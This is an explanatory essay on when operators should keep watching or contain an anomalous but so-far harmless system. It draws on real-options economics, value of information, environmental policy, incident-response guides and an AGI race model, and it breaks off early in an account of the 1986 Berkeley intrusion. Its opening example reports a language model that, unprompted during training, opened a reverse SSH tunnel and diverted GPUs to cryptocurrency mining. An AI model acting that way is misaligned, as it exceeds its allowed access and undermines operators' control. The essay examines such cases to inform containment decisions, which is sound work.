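# When to keep watching and when to contain a system that behaves strangely but has done no harm

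## The choice and a worked example

Sometimes a complicated system has done no serious harm but behaves in a way that its operator did not expect and cannot explain. Such behaviour is an anomaly. The system may be a computer network, a herd of cattle, a town with a new virus or an AI model with millions of users. The operator can watch, which means leaving the system running while gathering evidence, or contain, which means isolating it, switching it off or restricting it to limit the harm it can do. Containing a harmless system wastes money and can destroy the evidence that would have explained the anomaly. Watching a dangerous one gives the danger time to grow, perhaps until nobody can stop it without unacceptable losses. Economists, epidemiologists, meteorologists and computer-security engineers have worked on versions of this choice, and a calculation with five numbers is enough to show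 what it depends on.

### Alerts from the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an anomaly that surprised the engineers training ROME, a language model that can run code and use software tools on its own. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of severe alerts about traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers suspected a badly configured network rule or a break-in from outside, but the alerts came back at irregular intervals over several training runs.

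The engineers then compared the times of the alerts with records of the model's activity. The odd traffic always coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. Nobody had prompted the model to do any of this. In one episode, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from the inside to an outside machine that someone could use to get back in past the firewall. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining.

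On the first morning the engineers knew none of this, and they had four options. They could keep watching. They could pause the training run, which is a form of containment that operators intend to undo once they understand the anomaly. They could contain the system partly, for example by blocking all outgoing traffic while training continued. Or they could contain it fully by shutting down the servers and abandoning the run.

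Security teams have long had similar options. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, for years the reference text of the US standards institute NIST, lists shutting a system down, disconnecting it from the network and disabling some of its functions. It distinguishes between an emergency workaround for four hours, a temporary one for two weeks and a permanent fix. Its successor, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), warns that an anomaly may have a benign or a malicious cause, and tells responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker. It leaves each organisation to decide how to strike that balance.

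### Expected cost, signal and leverage

Suppose that on ten of a hundred mornings like that one, the anomaly is the first sign of something dangerous, and on the other ninety it comes from a harmless fault, so the probability of danger, p, is 0.1. Containing the system costs C = 10, in thousands of dollars or any other unit, whether or not it is dangerous. A dangerous system does h = 5 of harm in the first period it runs, and a further L = 200 if nobody ever contains it. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

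The expected cost of a policy is the sum of each possible cost times its probability, which here is the average over the hundred mornings. Containing at once costs 10 every morning, and ninety of the hundred containments are false alarms. Never containing costs nothing on ninety mornings and 205 on the other ten, an average of 20.5. If these were the only two policies, containing at once would be the right choice.

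Meteorologists have traditionally framed storm warnings as a single choice between protecting and not protecting. If protecting a harbour costs C, an unprotected hit costs L, and the probability of a hit is p, the owner should protect if C < pL. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr proposed a choice between protecting and waiting instead. Forecasts of a hurricane's track come out every six hours, so an owner who waits can decide again with a better forecast, though preparations will then be more expensive and more hurried. Regnier and Harr's corrected rule is to protect only if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, Regnier and Harr (2006) say that the traditional framing ignores this value.

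The same correction applies to the servers. While the system runs, evidence comes in: another burst of alerts, a log entry, in other settings a second sick animal. Evidence that tends to come out differently for dangerous and harmless systems is a signal. Suppose for now that the signal is perfect, so that after one period of watching the operator knows the truth. On the ninety harmless mornings the operator then pays nothing at all. On the ten dangerous ones the operator pays h for the harm done meanwhile and C for containing, and the containment may come too late. The chance that it still works, at a bearable cost, is the operator's leverage, q. If it fails, the operator bears the full L as well. Watching therefore has an expected cost of

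p[h + C + (1 − q)L].

With q = 0.9, late containment fails on one of the ten dangerous mornings, and the expected loss from watching is 0.1 × (5 + 10 + 20) = 3.5, about a third of the loss of 10 from containing at once. With q = 0.4, it fails on six of the ten, and the expected loss from watching is 0.1 × (5 + 10 + 120) = 13.5, so containing at once is better. The two options break even at q = 0.575.

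The option value of waiting is how much lower the expected cost is when the operator may watch first and decide later, compared with deciding now. At q = 0.9 it is 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. At q = 0.4 it is zero, since an operator who is free to watch is also free not to. (Economists built the theory of real options on the same difference, for investments that a firm cannot undo.)

Watching beats containing at once when C is greater than p[h + C + (1 − q)L]. Taking pC from both sides leaves the rule in its most useful form:

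(1 − p)C > p[h + (1 − q)L].

The left side is what the operator can expect to save by not containing harmless systems, here 0.9 × 10 = 9. The right side is what the operator can expect to lose by containing a dangerous one late, which is 2.5 if q is 0.9 and 12.5 if q is 0.4. Watching is better when the left side is larger. The loss from containing a dangerous system does not appear because the operator incurs it under either policy.

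Solving the inequality for p gives a threshold. The operator should contain the system once the probability of danger passes C / [C + h + (1 − q)L], which is about 29% at q = 0.9 and a little over 7% at q = 0.4. Two operators who agree on the probability of danger can therefore both be right when one keeps watching and the other contains, if the first has an off switch that is more likely to work later.

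### What knowing the truth is worth

The 9 on the left of the rule is the expected value of perfect information, the most that learning the truth before deciding could save on average. Richard de Neufville introduces the idea in a lecture at MIT with the decision whether to take a raincoat. The chance of rain is 0.4. Taking the coat is worth 5 if it rains and −2 if it does not; leaving it at home is worth −10 if it rains and 4 if it does not. Taking the coat averages 0.8 and leaving it averages −1.6, so a person with no forecast takes the coat. A person with a machine that always predicts the weather correctly would take the coat on the 40% of days with rain and leave it on the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. The machine is therefore worth 4.4 − 0.8 = 3.6. No real forecast can be worth more, so one priced at 4 is not worth buying, however accurate it is.

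For the servers, such a machine would let the operator contain only on the ten dangerous mornings. This would cut the average cost from 10 to 1, so perfect information is worth 9. Watching with a perfect signal supplies the same knowledge one period late, so its option value is the value of perfect information minus the cost of the delay: 9 − 2.5 = 6.5. At q = 0.4 the same subtraction gives −3.5, so the operator should not wait for the signal, even though it would be certain.

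Leverage thus has the most influence on the result in the example, and it tends to fall just as knowledge grows. In the study of technology, this is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge. While a technology is young, nobody can foresee why it might need changing. By the time the need is plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as he put it (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to the technology, and those with an interest in its continuing get in the way of control. An intruder who collects passwords, or a virus that finds new hosts, also lowers q, though by a different mechanism and usually much faster.

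If an operator is already sure of the danger, p is 1 and the left side of the rule is zero. There are no false alarms to avoid, so watching can only make the outcome worse. Both American guides likewise warn that deliberately delaying containment is dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or move on to other systems. The older guide adds that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable for attacks launched from its machines.

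Yet the example assumes that containment always works if the operator does it today, which is too optimistic for human intruders. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, lists early action among the common mistakes. An operator who resets the stolen password may find that the intruder has others. One who blocks the intruder's server loses sight of an opponent who can easily set up a new one. Suppose containment would work with probability 0.7 today, and with probability 0.9 after a period of watching in which the operator finds the other ways in. If the danger is certain, acting now costs 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 70 and watching first costs 5 + 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 35. Watching is better here, even with no chance of a false alarm, because it shows the operator how to contain the intruder.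 This holds only if containment becomes more likely to work over time, and an intruder who is also learning, or who notices the observers, will make it less likely to work.

### Signals that err

Most signals are imperfect. Suppose that this one catches 80% of dangers and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless systems, that the operator contains the system only after an alarm, and that q is still 0.9. Watching on the ten dangerous mornings adds a loss of 5 each, or 50 in all. The signal raises an alarm on eight of them, and each alarm adds a loss of 10 for containment plus an expected 20 for the chance that it fails, or 240 in all. The signal misses the other two dangers, which add 200 each. It also raises a false alarm on nine of the ninety harmless mornings, adding 10 each. The total loss is 50 + 240 + 400 + 90 = 780, or 7.8 a morning.

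Watching is still better than containing at once, but its option value has fallen from 6.5 to 2.2. The two missed dangers account for 3.4 of the drop and the nine false alarms for 0.9. The operator also needs more leverage, because the break-even q rises from 0.575 to about 0.76.

An operator is right to leave the system alone on mornings without an alarm, even though the signal is fallible. Of these 83 mornings, two are dangerous, or 2.4%, so leaving the system alone carries an average loss of 4.8, compared with 10 for containing it. Further signals might change that decision. The operator is also right to contain the system on all 17 mornings with an alarm. Only eight of them are dangerous, so most of these containments are unnecessary, but missing a danger is much worse than containing a harmless system.

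The proportions can be far more lopsided in practice. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* calculates that if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms with typical evacuation times, and in some places more than 90%. A long run of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that officials are too nervous, since it may result from a tolerance for misses that they chose deliberately and with reason.

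The error rates are the weak point of these calculations. De Neufville says that the arithmetic in the full calculation for imperfect tests is correct but the data are "spongy", meaning that the probabilities are hard to get and hard to prove. An operator facing a kind of anomaly that nobody has seen before has no record to show that the signal catches 80% of dangers. The upper limit of 9 can be calculated from p and the costs alone, without error rates, which is a good reason to calculate it first.

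### Pausing instead of watching

A pause seems to offer the best of both. The system does no harm while it stands still, and the operator keeps the ability to contain it. Suppose that a pause costs c for one period, keeps leverage whole (q stays at 1) and teaches the operator as much as watching would. With a perfect signal the operator pays c every time and C only when the system proves dangerous:

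c + pC.

Pausing has a lower expected loss than watching when c < p[h + (1 − q)L]. The right-hand side is the expected loss from delay. At q = 0.9 it is 2.5, so an operator should pause if c is below 2.5. At q = 0.4 it is 12.5, but the best alternative to pausing is then to contain at once, so an operator should pause only if c is below (1 − p)C, or 9.

| Policy | Expected cost at q = 0.9 | Expected cost at q = 0.4 |
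|---|---|---|
| Never contain | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Contain at once | 10 | 10 |
| Watch, perfect signal | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Watch, signal that catches 80% with 10% false alarms | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| Pause at c = 2, perfect signal | 3 | 3 |

The size of c depends on what the system was doing. If engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy, stopping it for an hour loses little more than the rental fee for the idle processors. The loss is much larger when a hospital network or a service with paying customers stops for an hour.

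An operator may learn less from a paused system than from a running one. In early 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on some Linux machines were using too much processor time. Logins that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the delay to malicious code in xz, a widely used compression package. But when he first started the login server by hand, outside its normal environment, the slowdown did not appear. The code checked how the program had been started, whether certain debugging settings were on and whether a terminal was attached, and stayed inactive if the conditions were wrong. On an older machine the same command took about half a second in the bare environment that the code required and a hundredth of a second otherwise. Freund could reproduce the fault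 at will only after he had worked out which conditions mattered. Someone who had taken the machine out of service to test it might well have found nothing wrong.

Shutting a machine down destroys some evidence. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, from the contents of the processor and memory, through temporary files, to the disk and archives, and they tell administrators to finish collecting it before shutting the machine down. Unplugging the network cable can also do damage, because a malicious program may contact another machine at regular intervals and, as NIST describes in the older guide, overwrite or encrypt the whole disk once the contact fails. The usual remedy is to copy the state of the machine as soon as anyone suspects trouble. This saves what is in memory at that moment, but it can't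 show what the system would have done next.

ROME's later behavior was important evidence. A paused model calls no tools and sends no traffic, so if the engineers had stopped training at the first burst of alerts, they would have had only one set of times to compare with their logs. That might have been enough, since the logs recorded the tool calls themselves, but coincidence became hard to believe because the alerts recurred across several runs.

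The example shows roughly how much information a pause can lose before watching becomes the better choice. Suppose watching gives a perfect signal at q = 0.9, for an expected cost of 3.5. Suppose also that the pause is free, but that examining the stopped system misses some dangers, after which the operator switches it back on and stops looking. Each missed danger then costs h + L, or 205, because the system keeps running and nobody ever contains it. If the examination catches a fraction d of the dangers and raises no false alarms, the expected cost is p[dC + (1 − d)(h + L)], which exceeds 3.5 when d is below about 0.87. Even a free pause is therefore worse than watching if it hides more than about 13% of the dangers that a running system would have revealed. The case for pausing weakens further when there is more to learn from behaviour than from records, but strengthens when there is less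 leverage to protect.

Partial containment can avoid some of this loss. A firewall that blocks outgoing traffic still logs each attempt, so the engineers would still have received their signal even though the tunnel could not connect. CISA suggests quietly reducing a suspect account's privileges when the operator does not want to alert the intruder. NIST's guides describe moving an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where the operator can watch the attacker with little risk of damage. If such a restriction added a loss of 1 and raised q from 0.4 to 0.9 without spoiling the signal, the operator's expected loss would be 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, compared with 13.5 for watching without the restriction and 10 for full containment.

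## Why waiting has value, and what takes it away

### Decisions that nobody can undo

The option value of waiting entered economics in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of wilderness that its owner could develop now, develop later or preserve. The owner doesn't yet know how much the land is worth undeveloped and will learn more over time, but can't restore it after building on it. An owner who compares only today's expected benefits therefore undervalues preservation, which keeps open the chance to use what they learn later. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance quasi-option value. Claude Henry made much the same argument that year and called the resulting bias towards caution the irreversibility effect.

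The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and delay brings information. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even a landowner who cares only about the average outcome should hesitate longer before building when these conditions hold.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give an example in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can spend $1,600 to build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth 0.5 × (3,000 − 1,600/1.1) = $773. The firm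 should wait, even though building now is profitable.

The gain of $173 is the value of seeing the new price minus the cost of delay. If the firm waited a year and then decided without seeing the price, the factory would be worth $545, so delay alone loses $55. Seeing the price adds $227, which is the quasi-option value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this quantity is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, and in the example the whole decision gains only $173. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) compares the same two amounts in its rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

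### The investment threshold

News rarely arrives all at once on a known date. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), valued a project whose worth, V, drifts up and down continuously, and Dixit and Pindyck built much of their book on the same model. The project costs I, which the investor can never recover. The value has an annual volatility of σ, the investor discounts the future at a rate r, and for every year without the project the investor forgoes a payout equal to a fraction δ of its value. The best policy is a threshold rule. The investor should wait until V reaches

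V* = [β / (β − 1)] × I,

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

If r and δ are both 4% and volatility is 20%, then σ² is 0.04, the terms in r − δ are zero, and the square root is √(0.25 + 2) = 1.5. So β = 2, and the investor should invest only when the project is worth at least twice what it costs.

The formula balances a larger profit against a longer wait. An investor who waits for the project's value to reach T makes a profit of T − I, but only when it gets there, which may never happen. If the project is worth V now, a dollar received when its value first reaches T is worth (V/T)^β today. Suppose the project is now worth exactly its cost of 100, and β is 2. Investing at once yields nothing. Waiting for 200 is worth 100 × (100/200)² = 25, which is more than any other target. Waiting for 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22, and waiting for 300 is worth the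 same.

The factor of two depends on these numbers. With a volatility of 10%, the threshold falls to 1.4 times the cost, and with 40% it rises to 3.7 times. It also falls to 1.4 times if volatility stays at 20% but δ doubles to 8%, because δ is what the investor loses by waiting.

An operator facing an anomaly can apply the formula by treating containment as the investment. V is then the harm that containing would prevent, I is the irreversible cost of containing, and δ reflects the harm that accumulates while the operator waits. But the model makes two assumptions that are not guaranteed to hold for intruders and viruses. The first is that the investor can always invest later at the same cost and with the same effect, which for an operator would mean that containment never becomes more costly or less effective. The second is that V moves in small steps, so it never jumps suddenly from half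 the threshold to ten times the threshold.

### Bad news

If the good price in the factory example is $3,000 instead of $300, building now and waiting are both worth thousands of dollars more, but waiting is still ahead by $173. The firm ends up with a factory in the good case either way, so a higher good price adds the same amount to both options. If the bad price is $50 instead of $100, the advantage of waiting grows to $423. Bernanke called this the bad news principle in a 1983 article: only the unfavourable possible outcomes affect the willingness to commit now. Maoz's *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* shows that changing only sufficiently high profits can leave the investment threshold unchanged.

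For an operator, the commitment is containment, and the bad news is that the system was harmless all along. The principle then oddly implies that the severity of the danger should not affect whether to wait. In the server example, this is true if leverage is perfect. The rule then does not include L, the loss from a danger that nobody ever contains, and the operator need only compare the harm done by false alarms with the harm done during a period of watching. If late containment can fail, the rule must include L again. A potential catastrophe is therefore a reason to hurry only to the extent that waiting makes it harder to stop.

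### Two irreversible costs

Arrow and Fisher's landowner could wait safely because a forest left standing can be felled next year, but a polluting power station left running may do permanent damage. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, compared two kinds of irreversibility. Environmental rules make firms spend money on equipment that they can't recover, which favours waiting. But pollution can linger for centuries or destroy an ecosystem, so early action has a "sunk benefit", which favours acting now.

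In Pindyck's main example, emissions add 300,000 tons of a pollutant to the environment each year, and the accumulated stock decays at 2% a year. Society can end the emissions permanently for $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but that figure fluctuates with a volatility of 20%, and the discount rate is 4%. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should end the emissions once the damage passes $16 a ton. Uncertainty doubles this threshold to $32, as in the investment problem. At today's $20, acting at once would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion.

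If the pollutant never decays, the cost-benefit threshold in the same formula falls to $10.70 and the correct one to $21.30. Irreversible damage lowers both thresholds by a third, and uncertainty still doubles the threshold for action. Pindyck also worked out a case in which the amount of pollutant fluctuates at random and damage rises with the square of that amount. In that case, the threshold falls from 13.05 million tons to 6.74 million if the pollutant never decays.

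In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty means a longer wait before adopting an emissions policy. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to a future stream of costs, while a short delay adds only a short period of emissions. This assumes that none of the policy's costs can be recovered, which Pindyck admits may be extreme. That assumption fits a power station's filters better than a firewall rule that an engineer can easily delete.

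The rule from the server example shows which side wins as each cost grows. Call the unrecoverable cost of containing a harmless system K, and the harm that delay adds if the system is dangerous H. Watching is better when

(1 − p)K > pH.

At a 10% probability of danger, one dollar of K outweighs up to nine dollars of H. At 50% they count equally, and at 90% a dollar of K outweighs only eleven cents of H. Doubling both K and H doesn't change the decision. Raising H alone eventually makes containing the better choice, however unlikely the danger is, and raising K alone eventually makes watching better unless the operator is certain of the danger.

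An operator can often change both K and H in advance. Making containment easier to undo lowers K, which favours containing early. Protecting leverage lowers H, which favours watching longer. Either measure can reverse the decision, even though neither provides evidence about whether a given anomaly is dangerous.

When both irreversible costs are present, a single threshold may not be enough. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes policy as following two thresholds, one environmental and one economic. The environmental threshold corresponds to the point at which an operator has no leverage left. An operator who watches only for strong enough evidence could pass that point without noticing.

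### When expected learning calls for caution

Expecting better evidence is not always a reason to keep more options open until it arrives. Pindyck reports a model by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning means that society should pollute less now if the pollutant is permanent and controlling it involves no sunk cost. If the controls do have sunk costs, faster learning can justify either more or less pollution now. Hanemann found that some conclusions about quasi-option value also need changing when an owner can develop land by degrees, much as an operator can restrict a system a little or a lot.

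In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general condition for when the prospect of better evidence justifies keeping more flexibility. Let x be the flexibility somebody keeps today, π their beliefs once the evidence is in, and J(x, π) the best expected result they can then achieve. The derivative ∂J/∂x measures how much a little more flexibility would then be worth. If it is a convex function of π, meaning that its graph curves upwards, better evidence tomorrow justifies keeping more flexibility today, and if it is concave, less. This is because better evidence pushes beliefs further towards certainty in one direction or the other, and spreading out the inputs of an upward-curving function raises its average.

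Leverage is a kind of flexibility, and in the server example the prospect of learning makes it more valuable in some cases but not in others. Suppose first that only 2% of anomalies are dangerous. With no signal to wait for, the operator would never contain anything, because the average loss is 4.1 without containment and 10 with it, so leverage would be worthless. If the operator expects the example's fallible signal, which catches 80% of dangers, it will contain after an alarm. Ten extra percentage points of leverage then reduce the average loss by 0.32 per anomaly, so the prospect of learning is a reason to protect leverage.

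Suppose instead that 10% of anomalies are dangerous and that the operator must decide tomorrow. Without a signal, the operator would contain every anomaly and so use the leverage on every dangerous one. With the same fallible signal, the operator would use it on only eight in ten of the dangerous ones, so the prospect of evidence makes leverage slightly less valuable. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the irreversibility effect is more common than economists had recognised, and that it holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. This condition is met in the 2% case but not in the 10% case.

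The precautionary principle, which several treaties contain, seems to contradict the case for waiting. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, summarise it as the view that the prospect of scientific progress should not justify delaying preventive measures. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when following the principle would be efficient. In their model, people consume something that may harm them later, and science will reveal more about how harmful it is. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

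This condition is demanding. Under the utility function economists use most often, it holds only when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below one. People with a coefficient of two would consume more now, because they expect to manage the danger better once they understand it. The precautionary principle therefore does not follow from uncertainty alone. Irreversible damage is a separate argument for it, and a more relevant one for an operator whose leverage is falling.

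### Harm that is already on its way

An intruder may have copied the passwords weeks before anybody notices odd traffic, and a herd may be incubating a disease before the first animal looks ill. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study decisions made when harm may already be on its way. In their model, a catastrophe is triggered when some quantity, such as the number of infected people or the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, exceeds an unknown level. The catastrophe strikes only after a random delay, and until then the planner cannot tell whether the quantity has exceeded that level. They call the probability that it has the legacy of the past. This probability rises when the quantity reaches a new high and falls with each period in between that passes without a catastrophe. If the average delay is five periods, a legacy of 50% falls to 27% after five such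 periods and to 12% after ten.

A high legacy can make the best policy more or less cautious, depending on how two levels of the quantity compare. The first is the level at which the planner would stop if past actions had certainly not triggered the catastrophe. The second is the level the planner would aim for if the catastrophe were certainly coming. When preparing for the catastrophe does little to reduce its damage, the second level is higher than the first, and the planner should enjoy the benefits while they last. In a simulated epidemic with a planner who gives great weight to economic output, the two levels are 50 and 110 infections, and the higher the initial legacy, the more infections the planner eventually tolerates.

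The advice reverses for a planner who gives more weight to deaths, because fewer infections now would make a collapse of the health system less deadly. Starting from 230 infections, this planner should impose a complete lockdown. If no collapse comes, the planner should relax it gradually, and infections eventually return to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but does not change the final level.

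For an operator, sudden unexplained growth is a reason to contain only if containing can still reduce the harm. Cutting off an intruder does not recover files already stolen, though it may save the rest. Separating the animals in an infected herd does limit the outbreak. When containment does help, the model also gives a reason to pause the system even if nobody examines it while it is stopped. The operator can learn from seeing no new signs of trouble during the pause, provided that whatever has already started would still show itself in that time.

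How much we can learn from silence depends on the delay. Liski and Salanié assume that its average length is known and that the chance of a strike is the same in every period. If a malicious program were set to go off on a particular date, a hundred quiet days before that date would be no better evidence of safety than one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In Collingridge's dilemma, people learn more about a technology over time but become less able to change it. The best time to act therefore depends on how quickly they learn and how quickly they lose that ability.

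We can extend the server example to show this. Suppose the operator decides in advance how many periods to watch, and each period gives a 50% chance of learning whether the system is dangerous, if the operator doesn't already know. If the operator still doesn't know at the end, they contain the system as a precaution. A dangerous system does 5 units of harm in each period, and leverage starts at 100%.

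| Periods of watching | Expected cost if leverage falls by 3 points a period | Expected cost if leverage falls by 10 points a period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 11.6 |

When leverage falls slowly, the operator should watch for three periods, though two are nearly as good. When it falls by ten points a period, one is best. If it falls by twenty, watching for one period leads to a loss of 10, the same as containing at once, and if it falls any faster, the operator should not watch at all. Even when watching is worthwhile at first in this example, it soon stops being so, because the operator learns half as much in each period as in the one before, while leverage keeps falling at the same rate.

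Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct after mistakes come to light, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In the example, this means making leverage fall more slowly. Slowing the fall from ten points a period to three reduces the lowest achievable loss from 8.0 to 5.4.

### Anomalies without probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability of danger, and an operator who has never seen anything like the anomaly may not have one. Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. The investment threshold has a similar weakness because it depends heavily on an estimate of volatility.

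However, an operator needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. With a perfect signal and 90% leverage, the threshold in the server example is 29%, so engineers who agree only that the danger is between 1% and 20% should all favour watching. With 40% leverage, the threshold is about 7%, which falls inside their range, so the objection applies.

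Two decision rules require no estimate of the probability of danger, but each has one built in, and it is usually far higher than anybody would defend for an ordinary firewall alert. The first rule is to minimise the worst possible loss. At 90% leverage, the worst loss is 10 from containing and 35 from watching, so the operator should contain. Under this rule, the operator would contain every anomaly whenever delay could add any harm, exactly as if the danger were certain. The second rule is to minimise the worst regret, which is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in hindsight. Containing a harmless system brings a regret of 10 and watching a dangerous one a regret of 25, so this rule also favours containing. It always gives the same answer as assuming a 50% probability of danger.

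A dislike of unknown odds can still be reasonable. Gollier and Treich list it as one of three effects that may justify the precautionary principle; the other two are irreversibility and the precautionary effect of future learning. Gollier and Treich also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to protect an industry from foreign competition.

When the plausible range extends to both sides of the threshold, moving the threshold may be the most useful response. A partial containment that increased leverage from 40% to 90% would raise the threshold from 7% to 29%, and the engineers could keep watching without first settling their disagreement.

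### Operators who do not bear the harm

The person who decides whether to contain a system may not be the one it harms. An operator who bears all the losses from containment but only a tenth of the harm will keep watching until the probability of danger reaches 80%, instead of 29%. That threshold is correct for the operator's own losses, but it ignores the other nine tenths of the harm, which falls on customers or neighbours.

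Environmental economists have found the same gap between private and social incentives. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* concludes that private decision-makers invest more than is socially optimal in a project that damages the environment. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why competitive markets are unlikely to produce precautionary policies, and why the same is true when pollution is global. The opposite bias is also possible. An official who will be blamed for an outbreak, but loses nothing by slaughtering healthy animals, has a motive to contain too soon.

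This objection limits what an observer can infer from an operator's behaviour, but the theory still holds because it works for whatever costs one puts into it. A company that keeps a strange system running may think the danger is small, or may think it is large but would fall mostly on others. Liability for harm brings the private threshold closer to the social one, provided the company would survive to pay.

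### Rivals

Competition can distort the choice even when everybody shares the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a human can. Waiting is the cautious choice in this model because it means not deploying, whereas an operator who waits to contain a strange system leaves it running.

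The first player to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the winner receives its value V, minus a share S that goes to the loser. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger. The catastrophe term appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the players race as soon as V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

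Suppose deploying costs I = 1, the system is safe with probability 0.8, a catastrophe costs each player 10, and the winner takes everything. Each player will deploy rather than be beaten once the prize is worth 1.25. After accounting for the risk, the leader expects to profit only if the prize exceeds 3.75, and the two players together benefit only if it exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 3.75 the "suicide region", because players in it deploy at an expected loss. If the catastrophe costs each player 100, the region extends from 1.25 to 26.25.

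Players who believe they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading appears to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 1. This offsets everything the player loses by deploying, so it would deploy for a prize of any size. Here the catastrophe does affect the decision, but a worse catastrophe makes the player deploy sooner.

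The cancellation depends on how the rival responds when a player holds back. In Tan's model, if the follower holds back, the rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. If one side's restraint led the other to hold back too, neither would suffer the catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would matter a great deal. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, but argues that the model describes players who have not yet started racing. Whether a particular race has passed that point is an empirical question.

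Tan also leaves out the value of learning. In the model, safety improves with research time, but Tan derives the threshold by comparing the leader and the follower at a single moment, so it doesn't account for what another month of research would add. Tan leaves it to future work to put a value on the option to wait. The model therefore shows how rivalry can override a reason to wait, but doesn't measure how strong that reason is.

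Two changes to the payoffs would remove the suicide region. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice D, though Tan concedes that no one could pay this in full when D is the cost of a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize. In the example, giving the loser 40% of it would raise the racing threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, the point at which deployment begins to benefit the two players combined.

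For an operator whose system is already running, rivalry mainly raises the cost of containing. If a shutdown sends customers to a competitor, the operator loses money that the competitor gains, so the operator's cost is higher than society's. Suppose that lost customers double the operator's cost of containing in the server example from 10 to 20. With 90% leverage, the operator will keep watching until the probability of danger reaches 44%, although the right threshold for society is still 29%.

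## Two intruders who were watched: Berkeley Lab in 1986 and the US personnel office in 2014

An operator who is certain of the danger should contain an intrusion at once, unless the intruder may have several ways in and the operator has found only one. Two American institutions kept watching for that reason. From August 1986, Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California let an intruder use its computers for most of a year while its staff recorded what he typed. In the spring of 2014, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, watched an intruder for nearly ten weeks. The laboratory traced its intruder to Germany. OPM expelled its intruder as planned, but a second one stayed in the network unnoticed and stole the files of millions of people.

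### Printers on every line

The Berkeley case began when the laboratory's accounting program could not balance its books because somebody had created an account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a government body, reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of its computers. Staff deleted the account, but the trouble continued. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer, and his colleagues then attached printers and recorders to every incoming line. Within a few days they had a printout of the intruder using a bug in a text editor to gain a system manager's privileges. They took him for a student at the nearby university.

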